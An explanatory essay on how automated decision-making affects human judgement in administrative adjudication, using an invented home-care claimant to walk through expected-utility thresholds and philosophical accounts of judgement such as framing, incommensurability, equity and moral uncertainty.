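# Effects of Automated Decision-Making on Human Judgement and on Administrative Adjudication

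## What administrative adjudication, automated decisions and decision theory are

In administrative adjudication, a government agency decides one person's case under law, such as whether a worker's injury qualifies for a disability pension, whether a refugee may stay, or whether a bar keeps its licence. The US Social Security Administration processes millions of disability claims a year, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025). Services Australia, which handles benefits and health payments, counted 468.5 million claims of all kinds for 2023–24 in its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-27* (2025). Agencies now use software for part of this work, and lawyers, philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about the result. Critics argue that deciding a case well requires judgement that no calculation can supply, and that officials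 who rely on machines stop exercising it. Defenders reply that officials are often inconsistent and that a simple formula frequently outperforms them. Both sides argue partly in terms of decision theory, the formal theory of how to choose the best act given probabilities and a ranking of outcomes.

Mrs Novak, an invented claimant, is 82 and lives alone. She fell twice last winter and has asked her local authority for a carer to visit each morning. The statute, also invented, entitles anyone who cannot manage everyday personal tasks safely without help to home care. Her doctor's letter mentions arthritis and dizzy spells. On the form, she wrote that she washes and dresses herself slowly.

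### Adjudication, rule-making and trial

Deciding Mrs Novak's claim is adjudication, while writing the test she has to meet is rule-making. Harrington and Sheffner (2021) draw this distinction in *Informal Administrative Adjudication*, a primer for the US Congress. Adjudication resolves a claim or dispute between specific people, based on facts specific to them, and binds them at once. Rule-making sets future standards for broad classes of unspecified people.

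Two US Supreme Court cases about taxes in Denver illustrate how adjudication differs from rulemaking. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had taxed the residents of one district without offering them an oral hearing, and the Court held that this denied them due process. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), two state boards had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver, again without a hearing, and the Court found no violation. It explained that the residents in *Londoner* were few and "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds". Mrs Novak is in a similar position to those residents, since the outcome depends on her own circumstances. The number of people affected is not a perfect guide, though. One federal appeals court treated an environmental regulation as a rule even though it applied to a single company, because many other parties had an interest in it. Agencies also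 use individual decisions to announce policies they intend to follow later.

Definitions of administrative adjudication vary in breadth. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, notes that the Administrative Procedure Act counts as adjudication any agency process ending in a final disposition that is not a rule. ACUS adds that most people use the term more narrowly, to mean "a decision by government officials through an administrative process" that resolves a claim or dispute. That wording does not clearly cover software that grants a claim with no official involved. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) lists terms for much the same thing in other legal traditions, including the German *Verwaltungsakt* and the Danish *forvaltningsafgørelse*.

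The contrast with a court trial is less sharp. In an American trial, opposing parties present evidence to a mostly passive judge. Congress used that model in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, whose formal hearings have cross-examination, written findings and administrative law judges who are unusually independent of the agency that employs them. Most adjudication is very different. Harrington and Sheffner describe veterans' benefit hearings at which no government lawyer appears and the adjudicator has to help build the claim, and a visa system that processes millions of applications a year through interviews and similar brief encounters, with few procedural protections. ACUS's *Best Practices for Adjudication Not Involving an Evidentiary Hearing* (2023) likewise refers to a vast number of federal decisions for which the law requires no evidentiary hearing. Courts usually become involved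 afterwards, if someone asks them to review the agency's final decision. Mrs Novak's claim is handled on paper, and she may never meet whoever decides it.

Discretion is an official's legal freedom to choose between several outcomes. If the authority *may* add weekend visits for people who live alone under the statute, an official can lawfully add them or decline to. Judgement means working out what a case calls for when no rule or calculation settles it. An official can need a lot of judgement even with no discretion. Under the statute, Mrs Novak *must* get care if she cannot manage safely, but there is no rule on whether dressing slowly, with dizzy spells, counts as managing safely.

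### Kinds of system and the roles they play

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a case, or to recommend one to an official. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) also includes software that only produces information on which a person wholly or partly bases a decision. The paper contrasts this definition with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which reserves its higher standards for *solely* automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The wider definition is more useful for government, because much of the software that shapes decisions leaves the last step to an official.

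Automated systems may use coded rules, statistical scores or language models. For coded rules, programmers translate legislation into instructions, such as to pay a set amount if the claimant is over 65 and her savings are below a certain figure. To produce a statistical score, a program finds which features were associated with an outcome in past cases and uses them to score how likely that outcome is in each new case. A language model has learned to produce text from a very large body of writing, so it can summarise a doctor's letter or an interview transcript, or use it to draft a decision.

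An agency could give any of these kinds of system any of three roles. The system can sort cases, determining which ones officials examine first or most closely. It can advise the official who decides, or it can decide alone. A claimant therefore learns very little from being told only that the agency uses AI.

Services Australia uses coded rules that can decide claims without an official. On 30 October 2024 it had over 600 automated processes, and it classes about 95% of its automations as rules-based. In what it calls straight-through processing, business rules check whether a claim suits an automated outcome, and software then processes the claim from beginning to end. If part of a claim needs manual assessment, an officer does that part and the claim returns to the automated track. The agency's web page *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use*, updated in October 2025, limits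 this treatment to basic claims with "predictable and repeatable outcomes". In its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, the agency states that it does not use AI to process claims, and that a human makes the final decision where AI assists with other tasks. The commitment to a human decision therefore applies to AI but not to the older rules-based software that can complete claims on its own.

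The best-known example of a statistical score used to sort cases is Quick Disability Determinations, a predictive model that the US Social Security Administration (2024) listed in its inventory of AI uses. The model screens new applications for those where approval is highly likely and medical evidence is readily available, and the agency moves these ahead in the queue. Its scores are based on historical data from millions of applicants' forms. The agency says on its current web page, *Super intelligence at Social Security*, that it has used such technology for more than 20 years. The score estimates how likely the agency is to *approve* a claim, not how likely the applicant is to be disabled. If past adjudicators were too hard on some illness, a model that learns from their decisions will tend to give claims involving that illness low scores.

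Statistical systems can help make decisions as well as sort cases. Roehl and Crompvoets studied four areas of Danish administration. One was property valuation for tax, where the authorities combine machine learning with coded rules to make about 1.7 million decisions a year. That system was still being implemented when they studied it. Across property valuation, illness benefits and farm subsidies, software made 70 to 80% of decisions without a public servant intervening. When a case called for discretion or data were missing, the system passed it to an official with suggested steps and took it back afterwards. In the fourth area, which helps people on long-term sick leave return to work, officials handled every case, and the software compiled data and suggested next steps.

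The British Home Office uses a language model to summarise the transcripts of asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide the claims. In *Asylum*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Alex Norris (2026) reported that the tool became operational on 27 April 2026. He stressed that caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim and must still read all the evidence. The tool advises caseworkers only in a limited sense, since it makes no recommendations. But a summary that omits a fact can still change a decision, and people sometimes follow a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong, a tendency known as automation bias.

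Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by a British campaign group, draws on ministers' answers and freedom-of-information responses about the Home Office tool that summarises asylum interviews. In the department's own pilot, 9% of summaries were so inaccurate or incomplete that it withdrew them, and later spot checks found a higher rate. Between April and July 2026, departmental experts checked 0.3% of the summaries. Asylum seekers are not told that a tool has summarised their interview. The group wants the Home Office to suspend the tool, so it has reason to emphasise the worst figures. The tool also uses GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so its error rate is a poor guide to newer models. These caveats do less to explain why so few summaries were checked. The low rate of checking fits an argument that *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) takes from other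 researchers, that generative AI makes plausible text abundant while organisations still evaluate text in ways that suited a smaller supply.

### Expected utility

Decision theory starts from a choice between *acts*. The authority can grant Mrs Novak's claim or refuse it. The result also depends on something the authority does not know, which is whether she qualifies under the statute. Each possible answer is a *state*. An act and a state together produce an *outcome*, so the four possible outcomes are a rightful grant, a wrongful grant, a rightful refusal and a wrongful refusal.

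The decision-maker then supplies two sets of numbers. Each state gets a *probability* between 0 and 1, and the probabilities add up to 1. Each outcome gets a *utility*, a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(act) = p(state 1) × u(act, state 1) + p(state 2) × u(act, state 2) + …

The best act is the one with the highest total. Computer scientists use the same structure. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) defines a decision problem as a set of actions, a set of states and a utility function. It defines a "best response" as the mapping from a prediction to an action, which can be calculated once the utility function is set.

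The usual justification for this arithmetic comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944; the proof appeared in the 1947 edition), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that a person choosing between gambles with known odds chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, provided her preferences meet four conditions. She can rank any two gambles. If she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C. If B lies between A and C in her ranking, she finds some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B. And if she prefers A to B, mixing the same third gamble into both in the same proportion doesn't change that preference.

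Utility in this sense represents how a person ranks gambles, not an amount of money or pleasure, and it can be measured from those rankings. Suppose an official regards a certain wrongful grant as exactly as bad as a gamble with a 1 in 4 chance of a wrongful refusal and a 3 in 4 chance of a right decision. For that official, a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful grant, compared with a right decision. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the ratio between two differences in utility is the same whichever zero point and unit are chosen.

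Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but outside games of chance they are usually unknown. The statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives both utilities and probabilities from a person's preferences among acts. Someone who would rather stake a prize on rain tomorrow than on a fair coin landing heads gives rain a probability above one half. Savage's probabilities are degrees of belief, so they apply to one-off questions such as whether Mrs Novak qualifies. The conditions in both theorems concern only whether a person's preferences are consistent, so an official who thinks wrongful refusals are terrible and a colleague who thinks they are a minor nuisance can both satisfy them.

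### Mrs Novak's threshold

Suppose the authority's statistical model puts the probability that Mrs Novak qualifies at 0.3. Suppose also that this probability is calibrated, meaning that about 30 of every 100 claimants given a 0.3 do qualify. A correct grant or refusal is worth 0, a wrongful grant −1 and a wrongful refusal −4.

| | She qualifies (0.3) | She does not qualify (0.7) | Expected utility |
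|---|---|---|---|
| Grant care | 0 | −1 | −0.7 |
| Refuse care | −4 | 0 | −1.2 |

Granting has the higher expected utility, so she gets care even though she probably does not qualify. If a wrongful refusal were only twice as bad as a wrongful grant, the −4 would become −2 and the expected utility of refusing would rise to −0.6. Refusing would then have the higher expected utility, so Mrs Novak would be refused care even though nothing about her had changed.

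The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let *p* be the probability that a claimant qualifies and let a wrongful refusal be *k* times as bad as a wrongful grant. Refusing has an expected cost of *p* × *k*, and granting has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Granting is better when *pk* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). With *k* at 4 the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2, and her 0.3 clears it. With *k* at 2 the threshold is 1/3, and she falls short. The switch comes at a ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3. (Scoring both right decisions as 0 is harmless, because only the gap between granting and refusing within each column affects the choice.)

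If a thousand claimants have the same score, the authority with the lower threshold gives care to all of them, including 700 who do not qualify, while the authority with the higher threshold refuses all of them, including 300 who are legally entitled to care. A better model could distinguish some of the eligible claimants from the ineligible ones, but as long as their scores are the same, the authority has to accept one kind of error or the other.

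Past records can supply the figure of 0.3 but not the ratio *k*, because somebody has to weigh the broken hip against the money, or against another person's place on the waiting list. Data can inform that judgement, since an agency can find out how many refused claimants later end up in hospital and what a year of morning visits costs. Records can also show which ratio officials have been acting on. If they have regularly granted claims at 0.25 and refused them at 0.15, they have behaved as though *k* lay somewhere between 3 and 5.7, but this does not show whether they were right.

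A test of "more likely than not" sets the threshold at one half, which in this model treats the two errors as equally bad. For veterans' benefits, by contrast, Harrington and Sheffner cite a Supreme Court opinion on procedural laws that "place a thumb on the scale in the veteran's favor". This implies a *k* above 1, but the law does not specify how far above.

### Prediction and judgement

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have built a theory of AI on this division between the 0.3 and the ratio. Their *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025), written for general readers, describes decision theory as assigning probabilities to outcomes, which is prediction, and values to their consequences, which is judgement. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019) gives the full version of the theory. It begins with the textbook problem of choosing the action with the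 highest expected payoff, given what a prediction has revealed about the state of the world. In the textbook problem the payoffs are already known. The economists ask how a decision-maker comes to know them, and they call this process, which takes time and effort, judgement.

Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a possibly fraudulent card transaction. The bank approves the transaction if it knows it is legitimate and refuses it if it knows it is fraudulent. It needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer or to pay a thief only when it is unsure. Mrs Novak's claim has the same structure, with wrongly refusing the claim in place of turning away an honest customer and wrongly granting it in place of paying a thief.

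If a home visit raised Mrs Novak's probability from 0.3 to 0.9, she would get care at any ratio above 1/9, so nearly all officials would agree about her case even if they disagreed about the ratio. If the visit lowered it to 0.05, the authority would refuse her unless a wrongful refusal were more than 19 times as bad as a wrongful grant. Better prediction does not settle the judgement about the ratio, but it can reduce the number of cases in which the ratio affects the decision. The difficult claims are those whose probabilities are still intermediate after investigation.

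In administration, "judgement" covers more than it does for these economists. It means working out what a case calls for when no rule or calculation settles it. Fixing payoffs is one example. Another is deciding whether someone who dresses slowly and gets dizzy doing it counts as managing safely. This decision comes earlier, because the 0.3 isn't the probability of anything definite until someone has settled what "qualifies" means.

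The 2019 paper by Agrawal and colleagues explicitly assumes, but does not show, that only humans can judge. Their reason was that AI at the time had no way to work out a utility function that resides in people, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed environments. They have since changed their position. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) splits judgement into "payoff judgment", knowing which action to take in a given state, and "opportunity judgment", recognising a chance to start or improve a process, and says that generative AI provides aspects of both. Anyone can ask a language model how much worse it is to refuse care wrongly than to grant it wrongly, and the model will produce a figure. The ratio is therefore outside the expected-utility calculation only in the sense that the calculation needs it as an input. Decision theory does not settle whether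 a machine could supply a good one.

Agrawal and colleagues also point out that fully automating a decision requires someone to specify the judgement in advance. Mrs Novak's authority would have to choose the ratio before she applied. A manager would enter a threshold, such as 0.2 or one third, and the software would apply it to her and to everyone after her. Coded rules and formulas also fix the judgement in advance, but without using probabilities. Australia's aged-care tool, for example, uses a formula to turn an assessor's answers into a level of home support. Someone still does the weighing, but does it in advance for a whole class of people, without seeing Mrs Novak's file, which makes it closer to rule-making than to adjudication.

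## Kinds of judgement that a decision calculation leaves out

Somebody had to draw up the table for Mrs Novak's claim before the arithmetic could be done. Philosophers and decision theorists have described at least five kinds of judgement that the arithmetic leaves out. An official may have to frame the question, choose between values with no common measure, work out what the aim is, notice that a rule gives the wrong result, or decide while unsure what is right. This does not establish what machines can do, since a language model can read a whole file without being given a table and can raise considerations that nobody listed.

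### Framing the question

Leonard Savage, whose theorem derives probabilities from a person's preferences, meant his theory only for what he called small worlds, in which a person has the complete table of acts, states and consequences. He explained the idea with two proverbs, which the economist Ken Binmore repeats in *Making decisions in large worlds*. You can always look before you leap in a small world, but a large world has some bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to plan a whole life by looking before every leap. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* gives the example of a manufacturer who can safely claim that no other design for a can uses less tin. The designer of an aircraft's flight control system cannot safely claim that a design is the best possible, because nobody can list all the conditions the aircraft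 will meet.

Mrs Novak's table lists two options, granting or refusing a morning carer. An official who reads about dizzy spells in the doctor's letter might wonder whether one of her tablets causes them, and ring the surgery. If it does, a new prescription may be more useful than either option in the table. The official might also ask whether the statute's test concerns an ordinary morning or a bad one. To raise either question, the official has to see that one line of the letter matters more than the rest of the form, which is different from estimating a probability or a utility.

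A decision theorist can fairly reply that the table was too small and add "ring the surgery first" as a third act, but only once somebody has thought of the call. The theorist can then calculate whether the call is worth making. Granting at once, the better of the two original acts, had an expected utility of −0.7. A call that established for certain whether Mrs Novak qualifies would remove that loss, so it is worth making if making it is less than 0.7 times as bad as a wrongful grant. Savage expected people to check their first judgements against one another and revise them until they were consistent, but a consistent set of judgements can still omit the tablets.

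The statistician Glenn Shafer (1986) argued more generally in *Savage Revisited* that people construct small worlds, and that an expected-utility analysis is an argument that compares a problem to the one a gambler faces in a pure game of chance. The comparison may or may not be convincing. On this view, an analyst who gives Mrs Novak a probability of 0.3 and a ratio of 4 still has to persuade others that her claim is enough like a bet.

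A scoring program that reads only the fields its designers chose will never generate a question about the tablets. A language model given the doctor's letter might well generate one, since its training text contains a great deal about old people, dizziness and medicines, but testing is needed to establish how reliably it does so. The need for framing therefore counts only against machines with a closed list of inputs.

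### Choosing between incommensurable values

Suppose the statute also lets the authority offer Mrs Novak a place in a residential home. Staying in her flat would preserve her independence, and the residential home would be safer. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good either. (Philosophers also use the word more loosely, for what Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls a "jumble of loosely related ideas".)

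The usual case for thinking that such options exist is the small-improvement argument. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave it in 1986 with the example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and Ruth Chang later gave it its name. Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh set it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which they revised in 2025. For Mrs Novak it runs as follows:

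1. The residential home is neither better nor worse for her than the flat.
2. The residential home with a room facing the garden is better than the same home without one.
3. The residential home with the garden room is still not better than the flat.

The home and the flat are therefore not equally good. If they were, anything better than the home would also be better than the flat. The home with the garden room would then be better than the flat, which would contradict premise 3.

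Hardly anyone would dispute the garden room's advantage in premise 2. Premises 1 and 3 are more open to doubt because they rest on an official's failure to rank the options. One option may be better without the official knowing enough to tell. That ignorance would also explain why the garden room doesn't settle the choice, since a nicer room does little to resolve serious doubt about how Mrs Novak would fare. John Broome and others attribute the failure to vagueness instead. On their view, "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and in such a case one of the three ordinary relations holds but it is indeterminate which.

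Chang (2002) accepts the argument but draws a different lesson from it. In *The possibility of parity*, she proposes a fourth relation, "on a par", for options that people can compare even though neither is better and they are not equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and Chang thinks a small step up the line cannot destroy comparability, so she concludes that he is comparable with Michelangelo too. Critics reply that many small steps can add up to a big difference, as when someone removes a heap of sand grain by grain. The dispute matters to an official because parity would make either choice reasonable, whereas an official who doesn't know which option is better still has a right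 answer to look for.

Decision theory can handle incommensurability by not requiring a complete ranking. This requirement, called completeness, was the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the mathematician Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how to do without it. A decision-maker can use a set of utility functions instead of one. Suppose the flat scores 8 for independence and 3 for safety, the residential home scores 3 and 8, and the garden room adds 0.2 to the total. The official considers any weight on independence from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable and puts the remaining weight on safety.

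| | Independence weighted 0.4 | Independence weighted 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 5 | 6 |
| Residential home | 6 | 5 |
| Residential home with garden room | 6.2 | 5.2 |

The garden room beats the ordinary room at every weight, but neither room beats the flat at every weight, and the flat does not beat either room at every weight. All three premises are consistent. The economist Amartya Sen's rule for such cases is to choose any option that is not worse than another available one. When the garden room is available, the rule excludes the ordinary room and permits either the garden room or the flat.

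The rule can leave a person worse off when choices come one after another. If Mrs Novak starts in the garden room, the rule permits her to move to the flat. If the garden room is no longer available when she reconsiders, the rule permits her to move from the flat to the ordinary room, which is worse than the garden room. Broome replies that a person may change her mind if she disowns her earlier choice, and that the problem arises only if she endorses both choices at once. An agency could apply this by keeping a record of its earlier decisions and the reasons for them.

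Caspar Hare found a different difficulty, which involves risk. Suppose two housing schemes each allocate places by the same coin toss. Scheme X gives Mrs Novak a slightly improved flat on heads and a slightly improved residential home on tails. Scheme Y gives her the ordinary home on heads and the ordinary flat on tails. X looks better because she is certain to get an improved version of one or the other. Yet whichever way the coin lands, what X gives her is not better than what Y would have given her. Hare argues for X, which also has the higher expected utility under every utility function in the set. But an official who chose X could not tell Mrs Novak afterwards that she had done better under it.

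A program that adds weighted scores into a single total will always produce a ranking or an exact tie, so it cannot represent incommensurability. A program that uses a range of weights can report that neither option is better and leave the choice open. Chang suggests that when the reasons the options provide run out, a person can commit herself to one option and so create a new reason for it. If that is right, Mrs Novak should be the one to commit herself, because it is her life. This counts equally against letting a machine or an official choose for her.

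### Working out the aim

Both the table of weights and the home-care threshold assume that the decision-maker knows what she is trying to achieve. Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends, and many readers have taken him to mean that the ends themselves are fixed beforehand. Aurel Kolnai disputed this in *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962), arguing that any means also helps or harms other things a person cares about, so choosing means involves weighing ends. David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), read Aristotle as also allowing deliberation about what an end consists of. Someone who wants an interesting holiday or a satisfying profession has only a vague description of what she wants, and her main difficulty is working out what would fit it rather than how to get it.

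Mrs Novak tells the official that she wants to stay independent. She is horrified when the official describes the standard visit, which is half an hour at seven each morning with whichever carer is on shift. As they talk, it becomes clear that she can accept help with her buttons but not a series of strangers in her bedroom. For her, being independent now means having a say over who comes in. The standard visit would defeat that aim, but she could stay independent in this sense if the same carer came each day at nine o'clock.

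One reply is that Mrs Novak had this preference all along and the conversation revealed it. A decision theorist can then treat her utilities as unknown and work out how much effort to spend on learning them, much as Agrawal and colleagues treat judgement as discovering payoffs, which takes effort. That seems right about her horror at the strangers. It fits less well if she was undecided and made up her mind by talking, because then there was no earlier preference for the theorist to assign a probability to. The theorist can still calculate once she has decided, but the calculation then plays no part in forming her preference.

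*Seven Elements of Phronesis* (Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues, 2023), a conceptual paper on judgement and automated decisions, concludes that machines cannot exercise this kind of judgement, because an automated system needs goals that someone has already set and cannot change its ultimate goals. The paper cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but Russell regards fixed goals as a design flaw that engineers can avoid. The law professor Courtney Cox describes Russell's alternative in detail in *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026). Cox quotes the textbook in which Russell and Peter Norvig call the fixed-objective design the "standard model" of AI and say it is probably wrong in the long run. They favour machines designed to account for their uncertainty about what people want. In an "assistance game", a machine tries to achieve a person's objective without being told what it is, and good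 strategies include acting cautiously and asking questions.

An assistance game assumes that the person already has an objective for the machine to discover. If Mrs Novak is still forming hers, the machine has nothing definite to find. A language model could nevertheless hold the kind of conversation that the official held, by describing a visit, noting her reaction and suggesting possible reasons for it. Its developers trained it towards their own objectives, but those do not determine what "independent" must mean for her. The danger, as with an official, is that it suggests an aim and she agrees out of politeness, or that it agrees too readily with whatever she says first.

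### Noticing that a rule has misfired

Suppose the authority's guidance treats anyone who has gone three months without a fall as managing safely. Mrs Novak has not fallen for four months, but she has stopped undressing and sleeps in her clothes in an armchair. Under the guidance, she should be refused, but the people who wrote it would surely be appalled by that result.

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws are general, but that about some matters no general statement is correct in every case. Equity means correcting the law in such a case by deciding as the lawmaker would have done if present. He compared it to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone. He also observed that young people can be excellent mathematicians but are not thought to have practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what a particular situation requires,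 because it takes experience. Koutsikouri and colleagues give the modern example of an emergency nurse who follows the assessment form but stays alert to the possibility that a case that looks routine is serious.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a related problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961). General words have clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, which he called their open texture. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Lawmakers cannot settle all the doubtful cases in advance, because they do not know every combination of facts that will arise and have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined, such as whether the children's pleasure should outweigh the quiet of the park. The word "safely" in Mrs Novak's statute has open texture. The guidance about falls, by contrast, is clear and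 calls for equity. Whether an official may lawfully depart from that guidance is a separate question.

The decision theorist has a strong reply, which is that the power to make exceptions also produces mistakes. Suppose the guidance gives the wrong result in 2 of every 100 claims. Officials who are free to depart from it correct one of those errors but make three unjustified exceptions, so they get 4 claims wrong. The authority would do better to have officials follow the guidance, even though it is sometimes wrong. Cox reports a version of this argument from the legal scholar Aziz Huq. A self-driving car that cannot cope with a kangaroo may still be the right choice if it handles squirrels better than human drivers do, because drivers meet far more squirrels.

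How often officials make good exceptions is an empirical question, and invented figures can be chosen to support either side. Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. Cox adds that an unforeseen case can cast doubt on the principle behind a rule, as well as reveal a gap in the rule. In the armchair example, the number of falls seems to have been a poor measure of safety from the start, so some claimants whom the guidance appeared to handle correctly may need to be reassessed.

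A coded rule will refuse the claim because the field for falls contains a zero. A statistical score will do little better unless its designers recorded where claimants sleep. A language model could flag the problem if a neighbour's letter in the file mentions that the claimant sleeps in an armchair. If nobody has written this down, only a visitor would find out, by seeing that the bed has not been slept in. Koutsikouri and colleagues count sensory perception and emotion among the sources of practical wisdom and consider most of these sources impossible to transfer to AI, but their argument is conceptual and does not compare actual decisions. In this example, the model lacks information that a home visit or a photograph could supply.

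### Deciding while unsure what is right

An official can know everything about Mrs Novak's mornings and still not know what ought to be done about them. Philosophers call this normative uncertainty. Cox distinguishes it from disagreement, because a person deciding alone can have it. Cox also distinguishes it from the technical problem of getting a machine to follow instructions, because a person can have it before giving any instructions.

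Suppose the official is undecided between two views of the statute. On one view, "cannot manage safely" is a strict test, because sending a carer to a borderline case takes that carer away from somebody worse off. On the other, the statute is a promise to old people that they will not be left to struggle until they fall. The official gives the strict view a probability of 0.6 and thinks refusing is better by 1 if that view is correct. She gives the generous view a probability of 0.4 and thinks granting is better by 10 if that view is correct.

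| | Strict view (0.6) | Generous view (0.4) | Gain weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse care | better by 1 | | 0.6 |
| Grant care | | better by 10 | 4 |

An official who acts on the more likely view refuses the claim, but one who weighs the stakes grants it, because the stakes multiplied by their probabilities are 4 for granting and 0.6 for refusing. With stakes of 10 to 1, granting is the better choice whenever the generous view has a probability above 1/11. This follows from the same algebra that produced the threshold for the claim itself.

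Cox uses cases like this against what she calls the Better Decision Argument, which holds that people have a right only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. She replies that nobody can build the better decision-maker without knowing what "better" means. The usual response is to program the most plausible view, which she thinks fails in two ways. It ignores the stakes, as a program with only the strict view would in Mrs Novak's case. It also violates dominance, the principle that one should not choose an option if another is at least as good on every view and better on one. For example, the authority *may* add weekend visits for people who live alone. Suppose the strict view finds adding or declining them equally acceptable, while the generous view requires adding them. A program that follows only the strict view might decline them, although adding them is acceptable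 on both views.

Cox considers a machine programmed with both views, their probabilities and their stakes, which would fix everything in advance and still do the weighing. Cox argues that this weighing requires a scale the two views may not share. The 1 and the 10 look comparable only because they are in the same table, but each view's unit of utility is arbitrary. Dividing all the generous view's numbers by 20 would not change how it ranks gambles, but granting would then be better by only 0.5, its weighted gain would drop to 0.2, and refusing would win. Some moral views have no numbers to weigh, because they hold that certain acts are simply forbidden.

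In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord suggest addressing this by rescaling views that share no scale so that their values have the same statistical spread across the full range of options. This gives every view equal weight overall, even a view on which very little matters, and such a view may not deserve it. Other philosophers reject the whole exercise. Elizabeth Harman argues that what a person ought to do depends on what is actually right, not on how she divides her confidence between moral theories. Cox says that nobody has solved the problem.

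Without a common scale, Cox's complaint about stakes cannot be supported by calculation, though an official can still believe that leaving someone to fall is worse than overspending. Cox's other complaint, about dominance, is unaffected because it uses only each view's own ranking. A program could meet it fairly easily by using a second view to break ties.

Cox would ask how much to settle at once instead of whether humans or machines decide better. Setting a threshold for every future claimant settles far more than waiting for Mrs Novak's file, which leaves room for a detail that changes how plausible each view seems. Cox thinks self-driving cars need broad rules, since nobody can debate ethics in the second before a crash, but that adjudication may exist partly to confront hard cases. Her examples come from courts, though, and an agency with millions of routine claims has much stronger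 reasons than a court does to settle most of them in advance.

Cox's argument concerns machines with a fixed objective, and she is cautiously hopeful about other kinds. Language models can act as "interlocutors" that point out where a judge's principles conflict or which cases those principles handle badly. A judge on the District of Columbia's highest court has already used ChatGPT to test his intuitions about what counts as common knowledge. The risks Cox lists include that flattery may make judges overconfident and that using the model may take more time than it saves. She does not test whether judges decide better with such help.

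### Weizenbaum and Smith

Two critics wanted to keep machines away from judgement whatever their design. One was Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. His *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) separates deciding from choosing. According to the summary in Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computation that someone can program, while choice is the product of judgement and takes in non-mathematical things such as emotions. Weizenbaum wrote, in a passage quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), that "judgment" was the wrong word for what a computer does, because a computer carries out a logical process that can have only one outcome. He also saw the habit of calculating in people, which Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023) traces to Hannah Arendt's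 remark that the American officials who made policy in the Vietnam years "did not judge; they calculated".

Weizenbaum wrote that computers could make judicial decisions, and might even reach correct ones, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concluded that "since we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom. Because he wrote "now", the claim is about computers in 1976 and might not hold for later ones. His point about single outcomes is also dated, since a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, although random variation is no closer to judgement.

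The philosopher James Moor thought such arguments were too hasty. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), he argued that how well computers decide is an empirical question and explained how to investigate it. Some decisions have clear standards. A bettor who keeps picking winning horses is competent even if she cannot say how she does it. Other decisions, such as a professor's grades, have fuzzy standards, so an observer has to examine the reasons given. Moor cited MYCIN, a medical program with over 200 rules that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its advice. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Mrs Novak's claim has fuzzy standards, so Moor would ask for reasons. That test was harder to pass in 1979 than it is today, because a language model can now write plausible reasons for either result.

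The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a similar distinction between reckoning and judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is skill in calculation, at which computers excel. He defined judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", as quoted in computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. By "dispassionate" he meant fair and open-minded. He thought that judgment also requires caring about the world and about the difference between right and wrong, and that nothing matters to the computers people have built. He feared that people would rely on reckoning where a situation needs judgment, and would be so impressed by reckoning that they came to expect only reckoning from one another.

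Mitchell believes that Smith's verdict still holds for language models, which can talk about their beliefs and desires but, in her view, have no self for which anything is at stake. She also says that AI cannot yet deal reliably with situations outside its training. Tests can check the second claim, and the results may differ between models. The first claim, about caring, is harder to test. It also applies more widely than any of the five kinds of judgement, because it would rule out a machine with no fixed objective as well as one with a threshold of 0.2.

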